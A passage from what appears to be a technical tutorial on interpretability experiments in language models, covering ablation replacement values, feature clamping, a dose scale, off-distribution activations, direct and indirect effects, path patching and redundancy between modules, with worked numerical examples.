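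Li and Janson measured the damage from each of these replacements on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts and contrasting prompts with random names. For the median module, the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. None of these four replacements gives the network any information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the last three to spoofing. If they are right, most of what the older methods measured on this task was an effect of the replacement value. The optimised constant did 88.9% as much damage as activations from the contrasting prompts, and the two methods ranked the modules similarly, with a correlation of 0.907. The correlation between the optimised constant and zero ablation was only 0.590.

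The optimised constant has weaknesses too. Like the mean, it depends on the balance of the dataset. When nine sentences in ten are plural, the best constant in the example rises from 2.24 to 2.86, nearly the plural value. For a module that always conveys something definite, there may be no constant that later layers treat as neutral. Li and Janson also acknowledge that an optimised constant may activate mechanisms that the network didn't previously use for the task, although they think this is unlikely for complex tasks. The concern is greater when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, because they then train many constants at once. For an IOI circuit with 1,000 connections, optimised constants left the output 32% closer to the full model's than contrasting inputs did, and 88% closer than resampling did. Some of that improvement could come from the constants rather than the circuit.

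### Clamping a feature to a multiple of its usual value

The replacements described so far weaken or contradict a module's signal, but experiments with sparse autoencoders often strengthen it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction has a feature, whose value is the amount of that direction in the sum, and most features are zero on most inputs. Researchers study features because they often seem to correspond to a recognisable topic or property.

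To clamp a feature with direction $d$ from its current value $f$ to a new value $c$, one adds the difference to the activation:

$$h_{new} = h + (c - f)\,d$$

The new value is usually a multiple of the feature's typical or maximum value over a dataset. Multiplying the feature's value on the current input would have no effect when that value is zero.

The experiment shows what the network does when the feature is very strong. For example, if clamping a feature makes a model write about bridges in reply to unrelated questions, a strong enough value of that feature is sufficient to cause the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much the feature contributed to any ordinary reply, where its value might have been a tenth as large. Later layers may also respond to an extreme value in ways they never respond to a normal one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) raise this doubt about published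 experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

The autoencoder itself adds a smaller distortion, because its sum only approximates the activation. Grant and colleagues passed activations from one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct through an autoencoder without clamping anything, and the approximations differed measurably from natural activations. Adding only the difference, as in the formula above, avoids this distortion because it preserves the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

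### The dose coordinate

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacement values on a single scale. Let $a(x)$ be the module's activation on the clean input and $a(x')$ its activation on the contrasting one. Write $m$ for the midpoint of the two and $D = a(x') - a(x)$ for the difference. A clamp at the value $v$ then has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{D}$$

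and the clamp that delivers a chosen dose is $v = m - \lambda D/2$.

For the example neuron on a plural sentence, $a(x) = 3$ and $a(x') = 1$, so $m = 2$ and $D = -2$:

| Clamp | Calculation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value, 3 | 2(2 − 3)/(−2) | +1 |
| Midpoint, 2 | 2(2 − 2)/(−2) | 0 |
| Contrasting value, 1 | 2(2 − 1)/(−2) | −1 |
| Zero | 2(2 − 0)/(−2) | −2 |

Zero ablation is meant to remove the plural signal, which would be a dose of 0. Setting this neuron to zero goes past the singular value and produces a signal more singular than any real singular sentence does. On a singular sentence, the midpoint is the same but $D$ is +2, so the same clamp has a dose of +2 and exaggerates a signal already there. An average over both kinds of sentence therefore combines two quite different interventions.

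The scale also shows how extreme feature clamping is. If a feature is zero on the contrasting input, clamping it to $k$ times its clean value gives a dose of $2k - 1$, so multiples of 10 and 15 give doses of 19 and 29.

Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that ordinary ablations deliver in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between the two answers. Setting such a neuron to its mean over a balanced dataset gave a dose near 0 on average, but the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 for individual pairs. Resampling donors from a balanced set of the same kind of statement gave a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the donor, with a variance between 1.35 and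 2.48. With all of these methods, the dose depends on the data and varies from pair to pair.

Large doses are common because the formula divides by $D$. If a neuron is 2.1 on one input and 1.9 on the other, clamping it at 1.5 is a dose of −5, although this moves the value by only 0.6. Such a pair is of little use for measuring a module's role in the contrast, just as a pair with a small gap in output is of little use for measuring the fraction restored.

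The formula applies directly to a single number, such as the value of a neuron or a feature. For a head or a layer, we can still use $\lambda$ to mix the two activation vectors. But the zero vector rarely lies on the line through them, so usually no value of $\lambda$ corresponds to zero ablation of a head.

Ahmad and colleagues note that converting a clamp into a dose is a change of variable and makes no new claim about networks. The conversion is useful only if the output responds regularly to the dose. In their experiments, the contributions of later modules changed almost linearly as the dose went from +1 to −1 and levelled off beyond −1. They tested this mainly on true-or-false judgements, so the response may be less regular on other tasks.

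### Activations the network would not produce

An activation is off-distribution if the network would not produce it, or anything close to it, on normal inputs. Large doses are an obvious cause, but ordinary patching can also create such activations, because a layer may never produce a certain combination of values even though it often produces each value separately.

Suppose the values of two neurons, plotted as a point, always lie within distance 1 of the origin, and that (1, 0) occurs in one run and (0, 1) in another. Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second, which is called patching, gives (1, 1). This point is at distance 1.41, so it never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues prove that, for any convex region of natural activations, some patches will leave the region unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which means the neurons can take every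 combination of their usual values. A dose between −1 and +1 keeps a neuron's own value in its normal range, but does not ensure that the layer's combination of values is one that occurs naturally.

Li and Janson consider the usual worry about off-distribution activations too broad, because such activations are a problem only if later layers respond abnormally to them. One can nearly always predict a neuron's value from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention on it creates a combination that would not otherwise occur. Rejecting interventions for that reason alone would rule out almost every experiment of this kind.

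Unusual activation values often don't affect the output. The next layer may give the unusual part of the activation a weight of zero, or may depend only on whether a value is positive. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless, but add that harm depends on the claim being made. An unusual value that cancels out before the output doesn't affect a claim about the output, though it can still invalidate a claim about the layers in between.

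They also construct a small network in which the same problem leads to a false conclusion. It has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network outputs "A" when their sum is above zero. Either the first or the second unit is active on natural examples of class A, and no unit is active on class B. A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Doing this to one of the B examples raises the sum from 0 to 0.5, so the network outputs "A" and the intervention appears to work. But the active unit is the third one, which is inactive on every natural example, so the intervention produced the expected output through a route that the network never normally uses.

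The same intervention can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a value that depends on the context. After the intervention, the network answers "A" when the context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without the intervention, the context value would have to exceed 1.25 to produce "C". Tests in contexts below 0.75 would therefore miss the change.

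Even a matched contrasting input can mislead in this way. Suppose the output is $y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every natural input and so cancel. The original input gives activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and an output of 1, and the contrasting input gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and an output of −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the contrasting run into the original gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1. This suggests that $h_2$ caused the whole difference in output, when in the unmodified runs $h_3$ and $h_4$ caused it. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in real networks, but approximate cancellation would cause a milder version of the same error.

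### Detecting them

The basic check is to compare the patched activations with natural ones of the kind they are meant to imitate. For example, a patch meant to make a sentence look singular should be compared with activations from real singular sentences. The comparison should cover the whole layer's vector, since the overwritten neuron may look normal by itself.

Grant and colleagues measured the distance between patched and natural activations in several ways. The simplest is the distance from each patched activation to its nearest natural neighbour. Another, the earth mover's distance, is the least total movement that would turn one cloud of points into the other. Natural activations also differ from each other, so the baseline is the distance between two sets of them. They tested three common methods on language models: adding a difference of averages, reconstructing activations with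 a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a learned part of the activation between inputs. All three produced distances above the baseline. The results show that off-distribution activations are common, but not that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

Grant and colleagues propose a further test of whether the distance matters. They fit a flat surface through the natural activations closest to the patched one, and treat the part of the patched activation that lies off this surface as abnormal. They then add the abnormal part to many natural activations and check whether the output changes by more than a chosen tolerance. If it does, the abnormal part can affect the output by itself. Otherwise, the patch probably doesn't undermine claims about the output, although the test would miss a change that appears only in untested contexts.

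One can also look for units that are active after the patch but silent on all natural inputs, which would have exposed the third unit in the small network. Grant and colleagues check that example by moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class A activations. The network then no longer answers "A", which confirms that the abnormal part was responsible. But that point is the average of the two class A examples, and the network doesn't classify the average as A either. The examples have sums of 0.25 and 0.5, while their average has a sum of 0. A value between two natural activations may therefore behave like neither of them, which is also a reason to be cautious about mean ablation.

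### Three methods on one model

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare replacement values on a large model. It tested whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, the researchers selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores, counting only neurons that supported the right answer. They then overwrote those neurons while the model worked on a different task. If the neurons are specialised, accuracy should fall mostly on tasks from the same domain.

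They did this on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with three replacement values: zero, the neuron's mean over a corpus, and its value on a version of the prompt with a different right answer, which they call counterfactual ablation. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
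|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The main conclusion holds for every method, since the damage is larger within the domain in every cell. But the size of the damage depends on the method. Counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy within the domain 2.3 to 8.3 times as much as the other methods did. The order of the domains also changes, with formal reasoning damaged most under counterfactual and mean ablation, and language damaged most under zero ablation. A statement such as "these neurons account for 33 points of accuracy" therefore means little unless the replacement value is also given.

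Han and colleagues explain that counterfactual ablation does the most damage because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas the other methods only remove information. On a scale where the original activation is +1, counterfactual ablation sets it to −1, while a neutral clamp sets it to 0 and so moves it half as far. Measuring the effect by accuracy makes the difference look even larger, because the smaller shift is often not enough to change the top answer.

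The selection of neurons also favours counterfactual ablation. The attribution scores approximate the effect of this swap, so the experiment concentrated on neurons for which the swap should matter most. Selecting neurons by zero ablation might have produced a different set and a smaller gap between the methods.

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and Janson, who found that contrasting prompts did far less damage than zero ablation. The likely reason is that Li and Janson's prompts had unrelated names and mostly removed information about the answer, while the prompts in the other study had a different right answer. The two studies also used different modules and output measures. Both groups call their method "counterfactual" ablation, so readers cannot predict the result from the name alone.

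### Measuring a dose–response curve

An experimenter can set the module to a series of replacement values instead of just one, and record the effect of each. The following procedure adapts Ahmad and colleagues' procedure.

1. Run each pair of prompts and save the module's two activations. Calculate $m$ and $D$ for each pair.
2. Exclude pairs for which $D$ is close to zero, using a cutoff chosen before measuring any effects, and report how many pairs remain.
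3. Choose the doses. A reasonable set is +1, +½, 0, −½ and −1, with one or two beyond −1 to see where the response changes. Ahmad and colleagues went as far as −7.
4. For each pair and dose, run the clean prompt with the module set to $m - \lambda D/2$ and record the output measure. A dose of +1 must reproduce the clean run, and a dose of −1 must match ordinary patching. If either fails, there is a bug in the code.
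5. Average the effects at each dose, separately for each kind of clean prompt (plural and singular, or true and false).
6. Fit a straight line to the effects at +1, 0 and −1, and check how well it predicts the effects at +½ and −½. If it predicts them well, its slope summarises the module's influence within that range. If not, report the whole curve.
7. Check the patched activations against natural ones at each dose, and mark the doses at which they are off-distribution.
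8. Calculate the doses that zero and mean ablation would have delivered, so that readers can compare the curve with earlier results.

For the example neuron on a plural sentence, the curve looks like this:

| Dose | Activation | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| +½ | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| −½ | 1.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| −2 (zero ablation) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
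| −3 | −1 | 1 | 8 |

The line fitted to the effects at doses +1, 0 and −1 predicts effects of 2.33 and 6.33 at the half doses, within about 0.4 of the true values. At −3 it predicts 16.33, but the true effect is 8. The output falls as the dose goes from +1 to −2 and then rises, so a single clamp at −3 would give the same effect as the contrasting value, but for a different reason.

A sweep over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small with the five doses from +1 to −1 takes 578 passes per pair of prompts, even if the clean run serves as the +1 dose, compared with 146 for ordinary patching. On a large model, it is more practical to measure full curves only for the modules that a conclusion depends on.

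## Holding other modules fixed to separate causal paths

In every experiment so far, the experimenter overwrites one module and lets everything downstream recompute. The measured effect therefore combines the module's direct contribution to the logits with its influence on what later modules add. Patching a head alone can't distinguish the two, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out. The experimenter can separate them by also clamping later modules.

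### Four effects as runs of the network

Suppose a later module M always outputs half of an earlier module A, and the output measure is their sum, $Y = A + M$. On the clean input, A is 2. The experimenter wants to know how setting A to 0 affects the output, and by which route. This takes four runs:

1. Run the network unchanged and save M's value. A is 2, M is 1 and the output is 3.
2. Set A to 0 and let M recompute. M falls to 0 and so does the output. The total effect is 3 − 0 = 3.
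3. Set A to 0 and clamp M at 1, its value from the clean run. The output is 1, so the natural direct effect is 3 − 1 = 2.
4. Leave A at 2 and set M to 0, its value from run 2. The output is 2, so the natural indirect effect is 3 − 2 = 1.

In general, let $a$ be the clean value of A, $a'$ its replacement, $M(a)$ the value M takes when A is $a$, and $Y(a, m)$ the output when A is $a$ and M is $m$. Then

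$$\text{total} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

$$\text{natural direct} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a', M(a))$$

$$\text{natural indirect} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{controlled direct} = Y(a, m) - Y(a', m)$$

The controlled direct effect takes two runs, both with M clamped at a value $m$ that the experimenter chooses. In the example, the effect is 2 for every $m$, but in a nonlinear network it can depend on $m$. It has no indirect counterpart, as *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) notes, because clamping M cannot block the direct route from A to the output.

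These definitions come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), James Robins and Sander Greenland had already defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", and Pearl renamed it.

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated and the drug does nothing without it. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter gives the patient aspirin both with and without the drug. Natural effects are hard to measure in patients but easy to measure in networks, where the experimenter only has to save M's value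 in one run and insert it in another.

### When the parts do not add up

In the example, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect, but they may not if the output depends nonlinearly on A and M. The table shows the same four runs for the original network and for two nonlinear ones. In one, the output also includes the product of A and M. In the other, the output can't exceed 2.

| | $A + M$ | $A + M + AM$ | $A + M$, capped at 2 |
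|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run (A = 2, M = 1) | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| A = 0, M recomputes to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0, M clamped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 2, M set to 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total effect | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Natural direct effect | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Natural indirect effect | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Direct plus indirect | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The product $AM$ is 2 in the clean run and 0 when either module is 0, so the direct and indirect effects both include it and their sum is too high. With the cap, A alone keeps the output at 2, so removing M's contribution has no effect and the sum is too low.

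Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect plus the indirect effect measured with A at its *new* value, $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$. In the network with the product, this gives 4 + 1 = 5. This indirect effect is the other meaning of "natural indirect effect", used for example in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025). The indirect share of the total is 1/5 on this definition and 3/5 on Pearl's, and reporting both takes no extra runs.

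A common mistake is to assume that direct and indirect effects measured from the same baseline always sum to the total effect. *CausalPrune* (2026) measures both effects this way in a nonlinear network and claims that they sum to the total under an assumption called cross-world independence. That assumption helps in estimating the effects from data but does not make them sum to the total. Reddy and colleagues also describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects as they define them, which is true for linear models but not in general.

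### Path patching

Real networks have many later modules, and "direct" only has a meaning relative to the ones the experimenter clamps. Path patching measures the effect of a single connection, from a sender module to a receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the method to study indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. It takes four passes:

1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
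2. Run the contrasting prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the contrasting prompt and every other head clamped at its original value. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original prompt again, changing only that input to the receiver. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and record the output measure.

The receiver can be the logits or one of an attention head's three inputs. The head compares a query from the current position with a key from each available position to determine where it attends, then copies information, called values, from those positions. One can patch a connection into the queries alone and leave the keys and values unchanged.

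GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, each with three possible connections, so researchers usually work backwards from the output instead of testing them all. In the IOI study, researchers first patched the connection from each head to the logits, which identified the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They then patched the connections from earlier heads to the name movers' queries and found four other important heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the subject, which is the wrong answer, and less to the indirect object. These four heads therefore help the model by reducing the name movers' attention to the subject. Ordinary patching could have shown that both groups of heads matter, but not that one acts through the other.

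Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that path patching can also distinguish. Module A might affect the output only through module B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A and amplifies the signal. Ordinary patching shows that both modules matter in either case. Path patching can test the direct connection from A to the output, which has an effect only in the second case.

The method also works for MLP blocks. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied prompts that give the year a war began and the first two digits of the year it ended. To measure the direct effect of the MLP block in layer 10, the study replaced the block's contribution to the logits with the one from a prompt about a war that began in 1701, while layer 11 still received the block's original output.

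Versions of path patching differ in what they hold fixed. The IOI study held the other heads fixed but let the MLP blocks recompute, so its "direct" effects include routes through MLPs. The procedures in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and in *Pathway to Relevance* (2025), on a model that ranks search results, hold the MLPs fixed too. If a head acts on the logits mainly through a later MLP block, its direct effect is large when the MLPs recompute and small when they are held fixed.

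### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum. They give each path its own copy of the input:

$$G = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. Changing one copy changes the input to one path only. An ordinary clamp on $f_0$ can't do this, because it changes what both $f_1$ and the output receive. Pearl calls the effect of changing one copy a path-specific effect.

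For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, with an original input of 1 and a contrasting input of 0. The output is 12 on the original input and 0 on the contrasting one.

| Path whose input changes to 0 | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through $f_0$, then $f_1$ | 4 | 8 |
| Through $f_1$ only | 7 | 5 |
| Through $f_0$ only | 10 | 2 |
| Through neither | 11 | 1 |

The effects sum to 16, although the total effect is 12, again because of the nonlinearity. The number of paths doubles with every block. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, so it has about 17 million paths, even without counting routes between positions in the text.

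For this reason, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test a set of paths as a whole. They keep the original input on the paths that supposedly matter, put the contrasting input on all the others, and measure how much the output changes. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of the average change to the change from replacing the whole input. It is 100% if the other paths make no difference and can be negative if changing them affects the output more than replacing the whole input does.

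They applied this to a standard account of how transformers continue repeated text, such as completing a second "N" with "athan" after "Nathan". In this account, an early head marks each token with the one before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time and copy it. In a model with two attention layers, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the later heads' contribution to the model's predictions. Adding paths through other early heads and from several recent tokens raised this to 55.2%, and then adding paths for a simpler tendency to repeat earlier tokens raised it to 73.5%.

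A high proportion explained shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that they are the only ones involved. If five identical modules vote and the majority decides the output, any three of them explain 100%.

### Clamping the late layers of GPT-2 small

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) used a second clamp to trace how an early module affects factual recall. They replaced the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP block at the last token of a prompt with its output on another prompt. When they replaced the block's output on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions.

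The change could have reached the logits simply by staying in the residual stream, or it could have altered what later modules added. To find out, they repeated the swap with late attention blocks, late MLP blocks or both clamped at their clean outputs. They then calculated

$$\text{recovered share} = 1 - \frac{E[(Y_{clean} - Y_{clamp})^2]}{E[(Y_{clean} - Y_{swap})^2]}$$

where $Y_{swap}$ is the logit difference after the swap alone and $Y_{clamp}$ is the logit difference after the swap and the clamp together.

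Across 500 pairs of prompts, clamping both kinds of block recovered 0.82 of the squared change (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.86). Of this, 0.17 was unique to late attention, 0.57 was unique to late MLPs, and 0.08 was shared between them.

Most of the recovery depends on late MLPs, so the first block's influence on the answer passes largely through them. If the change reached the logits only by staying in the residual stream, clamping the late blocks would have recovered nothing.

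The formula squares the changes, so 0.82 does not mean that 82% of the effect is indirect. In the linear example with A and M, the indirect effect is a third of the total, but the recovered share is $1 - (2/3)^2$, or 0.56. In the experiment, 0.18 of the squared change remains, so the typical change in the logit difference under the clamp is $\sqrt{0.18}$, or 42%, of its size without the clamp. A substantial part of the effect doesn't depend on the late blocks' response. This part may travel through the residual stream alone or through earlier blocks that the experimenters left free, and its size depends on which layers count as late.

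The clamp also acts on whole blocks, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't identify the heads or neurons responsible. They call the result a natural indirect effect, but the first MLP block keeps its swapped value throughout the comparison. The result therefore matches the definition that holds A at its new value, not Pearl's.

Guo and colleagues further argue that the difference between late MLPs and late attention would not arise if later layers merely depended on earlier ones in a generic way. This is less convincing, since late MLPs may respond more strongly than attention to any disturbance. Inserting random noise of the same size and applying the same clamps would test this. (Their main results, which compare swapping a module with deleting it, concern Sobol-style scores.)

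### Clamping the effect away

Clamping a module removes every effect that passes through it, including any the experimenter wants to measure. For example, head 8.6 influences the IOI answer largely by changing the name movers' queries. An experimenter who clamps the name movers at their clean outputs to keep everything else equal will see a much smaller effect from patching head 8.6, and may wrongly conclude that the head hardly matters.

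The simplest way to avoid confusing direct and total effects is to measure the total effect first and report it next to any direct effect, along with a list of the clamped modules. Researchers sometimes clamp later modules to keep backup modules from hiding an effect, but the result is still a direct effect.

### Values that never occur together

In run 3 of the linear example, A is 0 and M is 1. M is always half of A in normal runs, so the second clamp creates an off-distribution combination.

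Suppose the output is $A + M + 10\max(0,\, M - A/2)$. The last term is zero in every normal run, so the total effect of setting A to 0 is still 3. But when A is 0 and M is clamped at 1, the output is 11, and the natural direct effect is 3 − 11 = −8. This value is correct for the function but misleading about how the network normally produces its output.

Measuring the direct effect again with M held at the value it takes when A is 0 would reveal the problem, since this gives 2 − 0 = 2. An ordinary interaction can also make the two measurements differ greatly, so a large difference doesn't prove there is an error, but it is a reason to compare the combined activations with natural ones.

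Using similar prompts keeps the mismatch small. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on prompts that end partway through a range of numbers, which GPT-2 small has to complete. The model normally completed the range with a number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they replaced the output of head 5.6 with its output on a version of the prompt with random noise added, but was 88.0% when they used its output on a prompt containing a different number. They suggest that the head helps to recognise that the prompt contains a number, which stays true when the number changes.

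### Normalisation couples the paths

The final rescaling of the residual stream depends on everything in the stream, so a module can change the logits without adding anything to them, by increasing or decreasing the stream's norm.

In a simple example, the stream holds two numbers, (3, 4), and only the first contributes directly to the output. The network divides the stream by its length, 5, so the output is 3/5 = 0.6. Removing a module that contributed (0, 4) leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, so the output rises to 1. The module made no direct contribution to the output, but removing it changes the output by 0.4 because it changes the length.

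An experimenter can clamp the normalisation scale at its clean value, which gives this module a direct effect of 0, or recompute it, which gives −0.4. Clamping measures only what the module adds to the logits, while recomputing also includes how the module changes the weight of everything else. *Interpretability in the Wild* recomputes the scale in path patching. Transformers also normalise the input to each block, so the same choice arises for connections between modules.

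### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution estimates each module's direct contribution to the logits from a single clean run. For a module with output vector $h$ at the last token, its contribution to the logit difference is

$$\frac{h \cdot (w_{Mary} - w_{John})}{s}$$

where $w_{Mary}$ and $w_{John}$ are the vectors that the final matrix uses for the two names and $s$ is the scale from the clean run. (The full formula also includes some fixed details of the normalisation.) This is the same as the direct effect of setting the module to zero while clamping every later module and the scale at their clean values. One pass therefore gives a score for every module, without any patching.

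The score is easy to mistake for a total effect. In the linear example, A's attribution is 2, but its total effect is 3. The two can also have opposite signs. If M were −1.5 times A, A's attribution would still be 2, but its total effect would be −1, because M would more than cancel what A adds directly.

Early modules are the most likely to receive misleading scores, because many later modules can respond to them. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* studied how personas change a model's answers, and measured each MLP block's direct effect by exchanging its contribution just before the final normalisation. Only MLP blocks near the end of the network had a direct effect. Ordinary patching of the early blocks had a large effect, which was therefore entirely indirect.

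Guo and colleagues found a similar gap for factual recall. Direct logit attribution ranked the first MLP block of GPT-2 small 11th among the model's 24 blocks, while their swap ranked it first. Only the swap includes indirect effects, but the two methods also differ in the replacement value and the way of averaging. These other differences probably account for much of the gap, because zero ablation also includes indirect effects and ranked the block only 9th.

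## Measuring modules that back each other up or interact

Total effects can also mislead, because another module may compensate for the ablated one. Suppose the output is $Y = A + B$ and $B = 1 - A$, so that B is on only when A is off. On the clean input, A is 1.

| Run | A | B | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
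| A set to 0, B clamped at its clean value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When only modules A and B can produce the output, and B takes over if A is ablated, ablating either module alone has no effect. Ablating A while clamping B to its clean-run activation removes the output, which shows that A produces all of it in the clean run. A's total effect is 0 because B would replace its contribution, and its direct effect is 1 because that contribution is the whole output.

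### Redundancy, preemption and synergy

Two modules are redundant if either alone is enough to produce the output. In preemption, one module produces the output and keeps a backup from acting. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, illustrate this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, so her throw caused the break but made no difference to whether the bottle broke. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes the same pattern in language models. Two modules are synergistic if together they produce something that neither produces alone.

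The interaction term measures how far two modules are from simply adding up. Write $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ for the effects of ablating each module alone, and $\Delta_{AB}$ for the effect of ablating both at once. The interaction is the joint effect minus the summed single effects:

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - (\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$$

In the table, ablating a module means setting it to 0. Both modules are 1 on the clean input, except in the second row, where B is 0.

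| Output | $\Delta_A$ | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_{AB}$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B (redundancy) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A + B, with B = 1 − A (preemption) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A AND B (synergy) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (A + B)/2 (additive) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The signs swap when the experimenter restores clean values in a corrupted run instead of ablating modules in a clean one. For the OR gate, restoring either module alone has an effect of 1, and so does restoring both, so the interaction is −1. For the AND gate it is +1. Readers therefore need to know the direction of patching to interpret the sign of an interaction.

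Redundancy and preemption have identical rows, so these ablations can't distinguish them, but clamping can. In the OR gate, B is already 1 in the clean run, so ablating A while holding B at its clean value has no effect. In the preemption case, the backup is dormant in the clean run, so ablating A while holding the backup at its clean value has an effect of 1. Clamping later modules therefore reveals a cause hidden by a dormant backup, but not one of two causes that are both active.

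Rearranging the formula gives $I_{AB} = (\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A) - \Delta_B$. The part in brackets is the effect of ablating B in a network where A has already been ablated. The interaction is therefore the amount by which B's effect grows once A is ablated. In the preemption case, B's effect grows from 0 to 1.

Measuring modules only singly and in pairs may miss effects that involve three or more. Suppose the output is 1 when at least one of three modules is active and 0 otherwise, and all three are active. Ablating any one or two of them has no effect, but ablating all three has an effect of 1. Every pairwise interaction is therefore zero, and the whole effect is a three-way interaction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a group equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two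 or more members. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so measuring every term is impractical.

Comparing a group's joint effect with the sum of its members' effects takes less computation. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, did this for five models that answer questions about images. They corrupted the image with noise and restored groups of attention and MLP blocks to their clean values. Because some blocks had negative effects, they divided the absolute value of the joint effect by the sum of the absolute values of the single effects. The ratio ranged from 0.07 to 0.69, with a mean of 0.32, which they interpret as strong redundancy.

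This interpretation is doubtful, because effects of opposite sign lower the ratio even when modules don't interact. If two modules have effects of 2 and −1 that simply add, the joint effect is 1 and the sizes sum to 3, so the ratio is 0.33. Effects did differ in sign in these models, since only 61% to 83% of the single effects of blocks that support correct answers were positive when the models answered correctly. Blocks that act one after another can also look redundant, because restoring a late block restores whatever earlier blocks passed to it.

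### Self-repair in language models

*Interpretability in the Wild* reports the best-known case of self-repair. When researchers ablated the name mover heads of GPT-2 small, the model still completed most of the IOI task because other heads, which they called backup name movers, supplied the name. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported a similar pattern for whole layers, which they called the Hydra effect. Ablating one layer changed what later layers contributed, which offset part of the damage.

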